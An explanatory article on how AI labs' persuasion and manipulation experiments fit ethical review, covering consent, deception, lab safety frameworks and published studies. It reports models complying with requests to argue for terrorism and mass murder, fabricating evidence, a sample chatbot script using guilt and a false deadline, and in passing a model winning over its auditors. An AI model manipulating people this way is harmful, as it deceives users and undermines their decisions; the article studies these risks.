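# Ethical review of persuasion and manipulation experiments inside AI labs

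## What is a persuasion experiment in an AI lab, and what does ethical review do?

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test the abilities of their large language models (the systems behind chatbots), including the ability to influence people. A persuasion experiment measures how much a model's output changes people's beliefs or actions, or how readily the model tries to change them. Some of these experiments involve no human participants. In others, researchers pay thousands of people to talk to a chatbot that has hidden instructions to change their minds.

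Universities and hospitals normally require a committee to approve research on people before it starts. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB. It considers what could go wrong for the participants, what the researchers will tell them, and whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Persuasion research in AI labs fits this process awkwardly because much of it has no participants in the usual sense, and the studies that do have them often depend on participants not knowing the chatbot's instructions.

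### Persuasion, manipulation and two ways to measure them

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion broadly as any influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes threats of violence. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It includes deception, which plants a false belief, and playing on someone's guilt, which need not involve any falsehood.

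Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The wider usage suits a reviewer better because researchers seldom know in advance which of the two their model will produce. The two are also hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same conversation.

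The same paper separates outcome harm from process harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, and honest argument can cause it too. For example, someone may develop an eating disorder after a chatbot persuades them, with good reasons, to eat better. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which fails to respect the person's capacity to decide. On that view, a chatbot that exploits a participant's guilt does her some wrong even if her opinion does not change.

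Persuasion experiments can measure efficacy, which is how well a model's attempts at influence succeed, and propensity, which is how often it makes them. One can rise without the other. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) told a Google DeepMind model to use manipulative tactics, and 30.3% of its replies on public policy contained one, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced.

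Many published scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and counted each refusal as zero persuasion. A low score may therefore mean that the model argues badly or that it declined the task. Researchers who want to know the limit of an ability use elicitation, which means prompting or training a model to perform as well as it can. This is uncomfortable for a review board, because good elicitation here means making the model as persuasive, or as manipulative, as the researchers can.

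### Six kinds of work, and who bears the risk

The cheapest kind of persuasion research sets one model to persuade another. In MakeMePay, an OpenAI test, a model plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model into donating money. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get the second model to say a codeword without noticing the trick. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, used simulated targets to see whether models would attempt persuasion on harmful topics, and recorded Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro arguing for joining ISIS. Almost the only people directly at risk in such work are the few annotators who read the transcripts to check the automatic scoring. But people who rely on the results may be misled, because different tests can rank the same models differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.25 between their tests' rankings, where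 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and seven different models came first on at least one test.

Paid raters can also grade arguments. Kowal and colleagues describe OpenAI's ChangeMyView benchmark as working this way, with one group of people supplying the material and another judging how persuasive it is. Any risk falls on the raters, and it is mostly that of reading unpleasant text. Because they judge arguments that aren't aimed at them personally, the method is safer, but it is also a poorer guide to what happens when a chatbot adapts its case to the person it is talking to.

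When an experiment measures changes in participants' own beliefs, the participants bear the risk directly, and the effects can last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of what moved people was presumably false.

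Companies also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. A company might give half its users a chatbot that pleads with them not to cancel a subscription. The users bear the risk, though they came only to use the product. They may include teenagers or people in distress, whom a careful researcher would have screened out.

Training a model to be more persuasive creates risks for the study's participants and for anyone who later talks to the finished model, who hasn't consented to the research. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift a person's belief. The chatbot then produced at least twelve candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely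 available model, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, which matched or exceeded the effect of a version of the much larger GPT-4o.

Finally, some experiments test agents, which are models that can act through software, for example by sending email or placing orders. If the test environment has a live connection, the agent may write to a shopkeeper or a customer service clerk and try to talk them into something. These outsiders bear the risk without knowing about the test, and because nobody recruited them, nobody has a list of people to contact afterwards.

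A single project can belong to several of these kinds. The British experiments measured beliefs and also produced a more persuasive system. A board that looked only at the belief measurements could approve the project without considering the system it produced.

### What a board does with a protocol

Suppose a lab wants to know whether its chatbot can persuade people to support a four-day school week. It recruits 200 adults through an online survey site and pays each of them $5 for twenty minutes. They rate the idea from 0 to 100, talk to the chatbot for ten minutes, and rate it again. The recruitment notice describes a study of how people learn about education policy with AI. It leaves out that the lab has instructed the chatbot to argue for the change, and to use guilt and false urgency with half the participants. The chatbot will falsely tell them that their school district votes tonight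 and ask what sort of parent would stay silent.

The researchers first write a protocol, the full plan of the study, and submit it with supporting documents. The University of Rhode Island's *IRB Process and Forms* lists the usual contents: an application form, consent forms, recruitment materials, data collection instruments, and the researchers' training certificates. For the school study, the file should also include the chatbot's hidden instructions, because a board that saw only the questionnaire would mistake the study for an opinion survey.

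Staff then check the application. According to UT Southwestern's *IRB Review Process*, an analyst at the Texas medical centre asks for anything missing, then sends the completed application to a single reviewer if the study qualifies for a lighter procedure, or to the full board if it doesn't. A decision letter follows.

The Common Rule, the US regulation for research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund, sets the board's membership and powers. It may not cover a company that spends only its own money, but its procedure is a fair model of serious review. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the US health department's copy of the regulation, requires at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes, or refuse it. A single reviewer can approve a study, but only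 the full board can refuse one. The institution's officials may block a study the board has approved, but they may not go ahead with a study without the board's approval.

For the school study, the members would ask whether the design exposes people to more risk than answering the question requires. For example, they would ask whether the lab could learn the same thing without the remark about parents, and whether it has a plan for someone who becomes upset. They would also weigh the risks against the importance of the result and check how the lab chose its participants and how it will store the conversations. A likely outcome is approval with conditions, such as a milder script and a prominent button for leaving the chat.

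Approval covers the protocol the board reviewed. If the lab wants to switch to a newer model halfway through, or let the chatbot ask for children's names to tailor its appeals, it has to file an amendment and wait for the board's decision, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to participants. This matters for AI studies because the treatment can change even when the model named in the protocol stays the same. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gap of 3.5 percentage points in persuasive effect between two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training.

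If a participant believes the story about the vote and calls her school board that evening in some distress, the researchers should first make sure she is all right and then report the event. NC State University's guidance, *Step 4*, gives them up to five days to report it. The Common Rule requires prompt reports of unanticipated problems involving risks "to subjects or others", and "others" would include the clerk who answered her call. This requirement is also the closest this procedure comes to protecting outsiders whom an agent might contact. If the study has caused unexpected serious harm, the review board can suspend or end its approval.

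### Minimal risk, consent, deception and debriefing

Much of the review depends on whether a study poses only minimal risk, meaning that the harm or discomfort it is likely to cause is no greater than what people meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The school study probably meets this standard, since most adults have dealt with pushy canvassers and countdown timers on shopping sites. But the comparison with daily life is unreliable here, because daily life already contains a good deal of manipulation, and a standard based on it will allow a good deal in experiments too.

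Informed consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what its risks are. The 200 participants know that they will talk to a chatbot about schools and that they may stop. They also know how long the study takes and what it pays. They do not know its purpose, which a reasonable person might well want to know, so their consent is real but partial. Under the Common Rule, a board may accept a consent procedure that omits such information only if, among other conditions, the study involves no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done otherwise, which is one reason the judgement about risk matters so much.

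Many boards can consult the American Psychological Association's ethics code on deception, which the association was still revising in 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*. The code's standards, reprinted in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, allow psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective non-deceptive method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

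The school study contains two deceptions, and only one might be avoidable. The recruitment notice hides the study's purpose, and the board can ask whether a more open notice would work. The false deadline has no truthful substitute, because it is one of the things the lab wants to measure. Manipulation research therefore meets the requirement that deception be necessary almost too easily, so approval depends more on the other conditions, which are how much the result is worth and how badly the experience might upset someone.

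Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid from them and correcting any false beliefs the study gave them. Part of its purpose is to remove "possible harmful effects of deception", according to a textbook quoted in Athabasca University's *Principle H*. In the school study, the closing screen would explain that no vote is taking place, that the chatbot was instructed to argue one side, and that for some people it was also instructed to use guilt. The screen should also correct any statistics the chatbot made up, so somebody has to read the transcripts. Under the psychologists' code, participants may also withdraw their data, and they should get the explanation preferably at the end of their participation and no later than the end of data collection. A closing screen may not be enough, because opinions that a chatbot has shifted can stay partly shifted for a month,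 and a participant who closes the browser early never reads the correction.

### Realism against consent

Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes an old dilemma in psychology, that people whom researchers deceived might have refused to take part had they known the truth. In most deception studies, the concealment keeps participants from behaving self-consciously. The problem is worse in manipulation studies because, on one definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, manipulation is covert by nature, so a participant who knows everything beforehand is no longer being manipulated.

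The lab could run its school study in several ways. It could tell the 200 participants the whole plan, including the false deadline. They could then give fully informed consent, but the lab would be measuring how people resist a trick they expect. It could tell them only that the study will mislead them in some way, which gives them a real choice but puts them on their guard. It could keep the cover story and debrief everyone at the end. Or it could run a field experiment, which takes place in people's ordinary surroundings, by putting the chatbot into a real app for parents and counting how many users sign a real petition. The lab would learn the most about how a released chatbot affects its users this way, but none of those users would have agreed to take part.

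The conflict between warning participants about a tactic and testing it is sharper for some tactics than for others. El-Sayed and colleagues note that some manipulation escapes a person's awareness, while some stirs up feelings that the person notices. A lab could perhaps warn people about appeals to guilt and still learn something, because guilt can work even on people who know where it comes from. But if the lab reveals in the consent form that a deadline is false, participants won't believe the deadline, and the lab can't test its effect.

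Realistic experiments also need real stakes, which can harm participants as well as raise problems of consent. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, funds and supplements in their study because they would not defend doing real harm to participants, and they accept that this makes their findings less true to life. Simulated targets avoid the problems of both harm and consent, and Dementaviciute and colleagues say automated tests have the advantage of including forms of persuasion too dangerous to try on people. But when Akbulut and colleagues also generated synthetic dialogues, the model used manipulative tactics more often in them than in the human dialogues, so a simulation can evidently misrepresent the model's behaviour as well as the human response.

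## Why do labs measure persuasion, and what have they found?

Companies test how persuasive their models are largely because their own safety frameworks, and later a European code, have called for it. These frameworks are published policies on which dangerous abilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. The main worry is misuse, since a campaign, a fraudster or a government could use a persuasive model in millions of conversations at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the danger that a model with aims its makers did not intend might win over the people who audit it.

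### OpenAI drops persuasion, and partly restores it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each new model low, medium, high or critical in every category, and could release it only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. A model was critical for persuasion if it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025). OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 as medium.

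In April 2025 OpenAI published a second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, an ability must be measurable and offer a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

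OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but does not say which of them it fails. The last is a likely candidate, because propaganda tends to work slowly and opponents can answer it. OpenAI adds that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards for showing where a picture or video came from. Outside the framework, it also relies on a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its published rules for model behaviour, and its investigations of covert influence campaigns.

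Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be turning a core risk into a matter for regulators, society or its ordinary usage policies. Mowshowitz, who objected more sharply, accepted that society has to deal with much everyday persuasion but argued that no social response could cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. Mowshowitz added that a preparedness framework exists to watch for such abilities long before they arrive.

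This objection is hard to answer because OpenAI had a milder option. Its framework has a second list, Research Categories, for dangers that don't meet the criteria but deserve further work on threat models and tests. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list but left persuasion off it. The company promises to publish test results only for the categories it tracks, so outsiders can no longer count on a persuasion score with each major release.

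Persuasion returned in 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets out testable tiers of ability for the other three (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model), but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may well catch a network of fake accounts, but it seems much less likely to catch a chatbot that gradually shifts ordinary users' opinions, because each conversation may look harmless on its own.

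### Google DeepMind and the European code

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation, based on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A company representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

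Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model, the company would have to make a structured argument, called a safety case, that its safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable.

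This level is still provisional, and the company warns that it may change substantially. The April revision also added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, but none for manipulation. Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for a highly manipulative model, saying that the harm would develop slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI also cited society's role when it dropped the category.

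The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies an outside reason to look at manipulation. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter, which applies to developers of the most advanced models. Under that chapter, developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

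The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), which campaigns on democratic participation, welcomed the mention of manipulation but found the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic life. The definition also contains no measurable threshold, so one company can run experiments on people while another lists the risk and postpones measuring it.

### Grading arguments and staging conversations

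OpenAI's ChangeMyView test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive replies by forum members, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The test result is the probability that a model's reply gets a higher grade than a human one. In its system card for o1 (2024), the technical report released with the model, OpenAI put this probability at roughly 80% to 90% for its recent models and treated anything above 95% as clearly superhuman.

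The evaluators judge arguments meant for someone else, and unpaid forum members wrote the human arguments. Even a score above 95% would therefore not show that a model changes minds better than a professional can.

OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay test one model against another and use a simple rule for winning instead of evaluators. In MakeMePay, OpenAI tells the target model that it has $100 to use as it likes, and tells the con artist to get donations without explaining how. OpenAI then measures how often the con artist gets any money and how much it takes. In MakeMeSay, the manipulator has to get its partner to say a codeword before the manipulator does, and it loses if the partner can guess the codeword afterwards. Both scores depend heavily on the target, because a more gullible model will make the same persuader look more dangerous.

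Anthropic took a more direct approach in 2024 by asking people about their own opinions. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues chose 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for each side. Human writers and several versions of Anthropic's model Claude then wrote arguments of about 250 words. The researchers gave the models four sets of instructions, one of which let them make up evidence. Each of 3,832 participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated it again.

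Newer versions of Claude were generally more persuasive than older ones. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between the human writers and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model they tested. The arguments with invented evidence worked best. The study is now mostly of historical interest because Claude 3 Opus is long outdated and each argument was a single block of text, so the model couldn't answer a reader's objections.

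It would be unethical to use this design to study recruitment for terrorism. For such topics, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether a model will attempt persuasion. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval, built at the research organisation FAR.AI, uses 600 statements that range from harmless opinions about cake to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, starting from a set belief, and a third reads the persuader's messages and records whether they contain an attempt at persuasion. The score does not depend on whether the simulated user's belief changes.

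In August 2025 every model complied on the harmless topics, and even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious, attempted persuasion in around 30% of the most harmful cases. Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including requests to promote torture and mass murder. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied in 35% of such cases.

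The exact rates depend on the setup. Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time after the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the exchange as a research study and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. With the model's reasoning set to high, the rate fell to about 25%. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures are better evidence of how quickly a safeguard can weaken between releases than of how current models behave.

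### What a test without people can show

Researchers can use tests with no human targets to check whether a model refuses, and can repeat them cheaply on every new version. These tests don't show how many people the model would persuade, because a simulated user's replies are only another model's prediction of what a person would say.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation experiments on people as the foundation for testing Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety report, the company reported that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. Kowal and colleagues object that the estimated odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment had too little data to distinguish a real increase from chance, so the lack of a significant difference was only weak reassurance. Review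 boards should also consider sample size, because a study that is too small exposes participants to manipulation and may not answer the safety question.

### AI against expert persuaders

The largest direct comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people online for four experiments. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then matched them with either an AI model or a live human persuader for a text conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. Afterward, they rated the statement again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic.

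The human side had several advantages. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. Some debaters returned for a second contest after eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The table gives Hackenburg and colleagues' results in points on the 0–100 scale.

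| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its average reply was 294 words long and began within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters. The restriction also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

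The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This makes debriefing awkward, because participants who are told that they were talking to an AI still don't know which of its 37 claims were wrong.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence.

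Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants re-rated the policy statements. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, which is small but still a lot to remain from one short conversation. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

### Campaign adverts and real petitions

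*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI models to political campaign videos. Its two experiments tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on a total of 19,145 people. The models argued about raising the US federal minimum wage, or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. On the immigration question, a conversation with a model raised the share of people supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5.

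The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation lasted seven turns and contained over 600 words from the chatbot. A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers adjusted an estimate from an earlier study. On that basis, the models' effect was 13.6 points and the advert's was 5.9. These figures count people who ended up on one side of a question, so they are not comparable with average movements on a 100-point scale.

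In the second experiment Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 last, at 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 between them. These averages are too uncertain for the order to carry much weight, though Claude also led and Grok also trailed in the first experiment. Telling GPT-5 to rely on information cut its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, while the same instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive. A lab that tests only one prompt may therefore badly underestimate how persuasive its model can be. Refusals offered no protection either, since Chen and colleagues recorded none in the first experiment, and in the second a model declined to argue its side in only one conversation.

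The concern covers actions as well as opinions, because people may change their minds without acting, or act without changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The models were instructed to win a signature without revealing that they were trying to persuade. After conversations averaging about seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

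The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. A modest relationship is still possible with so few data points, but the detailed results are consistent with the finding. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the least effective of the eight ways to get a signature, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies, including emotional appeals and warnings of future regret, raised signing by 23.7 points.

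Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already did. A reviewer who looked only at changes of opinion would miss much of the effect on existing supporters.

### Why minimal risk needs an argument

The minimal-risk standard compares a study's risks with those of daily life, and these experiments make that comparison possible. AI models had larger effects in these tests than campaign adverts or charity canvassers, which are both ordinary sources of persuasion. Most people who chat with AI are not talking to a model secretly instructed to change their minds. This weakens the argument, which a researcher might make, that the studies resemble daily life because so many people already use AI.

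A better defence, and a fairly convincing one for the studies described here, is that they did little harm. Changing someone's opinion about the minimum wage doesn't injure them, most of the change fades within a year, and the donations amounted to pennies. But this defence depends on mild topics and low-stakes actions, and a lab that wants to measure dangerous persuasion has reasons to avoid both. Spending the same 14 minutes on whether to stop taking a medicine, with the same indifference to accuracy, could do lasting damage even if the effect on the average participant wore off.

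A board can still find that a particular persuasion study poses minimal risk, but the researchers should have to show why, based on the topic, whether what the model will say is true, and what participants might do as a result. Some of those actions have effects that outlast the study. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who signed a petition gave their name and email address to a campaigning organisation and agreed to receive its messages. Debriefing these participants does not remove them from the mailing list.

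## Which rules on human research reach a private AI lab?

In the United States, no general federal rule requires a private company to submit a persuasion experiment it funds itself to a review board or to argue that the experiment poses minimal risk. A Maryland statute may require review for research in that state. The European Union bans some manipulative AI systems but does not restrict most research on them. The gap in the US federal rules exists because Congress and the agencies applied them mainly to government-funded research.

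### How the rules came to follow government money

In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment listed ten principles for research on people, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first required voluntary consent. The Code did not become American law, and for decades US researchers largely set their own limits.

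Those limits allowed Stanley Milgram's obedience studies at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory, and an experimenter instructed them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest switch, and many sweated and trembled. Their distress came from what they believed they were doing to someone else. A manipulation study can cause the same kind of harm if a chatbot talks people into something they are later ashamed of.

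The Tuskegee syphilis study did far more damage, and it changed the law. From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama, hid the diagnosis from them, and kept them from penicillin after it became the standard treatment. The study ended in 1972 after a press report exposed it. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required review boards at institutions seeking certain federal health grants and created a national commission to work out the ethical principles. The government published its first regulations on human subjects the same year, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017).

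The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 rests on three principles, which the Harvard Law School Project on Disability's *Belmont Report Plain Language Summary* (2026) lists as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons, the basis for informed consent, means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means reducing harm and making sure the expected benefits justify the remaining risk. Justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who gains from it, which is a fair question when a company pays online workers a few dollars to help test its product.

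In 1991, fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the same set of regulations based on these principles, which is why it is called the Common Rule. Most of the current version has applied since January 2019, and a later rule from HHS (2024) made no substantive changes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) still describes the Common Rule as governing research that federal agencies support.

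### What counts as research, and who counts as a subject

If a federal agency paid for the study of the four-day school week, the first question would be whether the study counts as research. HHS's published copy of the regulation defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The school study qualifies if the lab wants to learn how chatbots persuade people. A product team that compares two cancellation messages could argue that its work isn't research because it only wants to know which message works in its own app.

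Persuasion tests for a safety framework fall between these cases. Labs publish the results, compare them with those of earlier models and draw conclusions about how AI can affect people's opinions. A company might describe the tests as checks on a single model, but it would be hard to maintain that it seeks no general knowledge.

The regulation defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research, so a conversation with a chatbot counts even if no researcher speaks to the participant. The 200 people in the school study are subjects. So are the users in an A/B test that counts as research, because the definition doesn't depend on whether people know about the study. A test between two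 models has no human subjects, and neither does an analysis of old chat logs if the researchers cannot readily tell who wrote them.

The words "about whom" are harder to apply in some cases. An annotator who marks whether a transcript contains a lie supplies information about the transcript, but a rater who reports how persuasive she finds an argument arguably also supplies information about herself. When an AI agent emails a shopkeeper, he is probably a subject if the researchers study how he responds, but perhaps not if they only record what the agent wrote, even though he receives the same email in both cases.

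### The exemption for benign interventions

Even a federally funded persuasion study may avoid full review, because section 46.104(d)(3) exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The separate exemption for surveys and interviews does not cover such a study, because a conversation meant to change someone's mind is an intervention. Ohio University's *Exempt Categories revised Common Rule 2019* (2019) reproduces the main conditions for benign interventions. The intervention must be harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the investigator must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. In one of the regulation's examples, people divide a small sum of cash between themselves and someone else, which is similar to the British experiment on donations to Save the Children.

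If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purposes of a study, the exemption applies only to participants who agreed beforehand to be deceived. HHS (2017) published a federal advisory committee's recommendations on how to interpret the exemption's conditions. The recommendations are not binding, but they are detailed enough to apply to the school study.

| Condition | The committee's reading | The school study |
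|---|---|---|
| Brief | A few minutes to a few hours, all on one day; separate data collection may continue for longer | The ten-minute conversation qualifies |
| Agreement in advance | Participants must know that they are in a study, though explicit consent is not always necessary | Paid participants qualify; unsuspecting app users would not |
| Deception | Participants must first learn that researchers will mislead them or keep them unaware of the purpose | The recruitment notice fails, because it omits this |
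| No expected harm, offence or embarrassment | Boredom and mild stress are acceptable | The plain version may qualify; the version that uses guilt probably does not |

The committee's closest example to the guilt version is a simulated dating app. Students agree to take part knowing that the researchers are withholding some of the study's aims and methods, and a supposed date who works for the study then rejects each of them. The committee refused the exemption because many students would feel shame or humiliation, and some would feel it again during the debriefing. It accepted a study of restaurant tipping in which customers knew only that the researchers would explain certain details later. It refused to exempt two weeks of nightly music in a nursing home because it considered the music harmless but not brief. A study of whether a companion chatbot changes people's views over several weeks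 would also be too long to qualify.

The condition about lasting impact needs more thought in persuasion research than in most psychology because part of the effect can remain a month later. A false belief about a medicine is an adverse effect, but a changed opinion about school hours isn't obviously one. The researcher who designed the study is a poor judge of whether its effects are adverse. Federal guidance from 1995, quoted by the Maryland Attorney General (2002), advises institutions not to let investigators decide that their own research is exempt.

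### When a board can waive consent

Some experiments would not work if the researchers asked for consent first. Section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule lets a board waive consent for such a study, or let the researchers leave out parts of the consent process. The board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that it could not practicably be done without the waiver, and that the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. If the study uses identifiable private information, the board must also find that it could not practicably be done without the identifying details. Where appropriate, the researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards.

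The condition about rights is the hardest one for manipulation research to meet. If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as the idea of process harm implies, a board can hardly find that manipulating them without their consent does not affect their rights. A board that counts only outcomes could approve the same study, as long as the topic was mild. The regulation does not settle which view is right. Boards may also disagree about the word "practicably", because asking for consent may make some studies impossible but others only slower and more expensive.

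### Why private money makes the difference

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, once the agency has taken steps to apply it. The rule can cover private companies, since it defines an institution as "any public or private entity". Unless the school study was exempt, an AI company that took a National Science Foundation grant for it would have to promise in writing to follow the rule and certify that a review board had approved the study before starting. Neither requirement would apply if the company paid for the same study from its own revenue.

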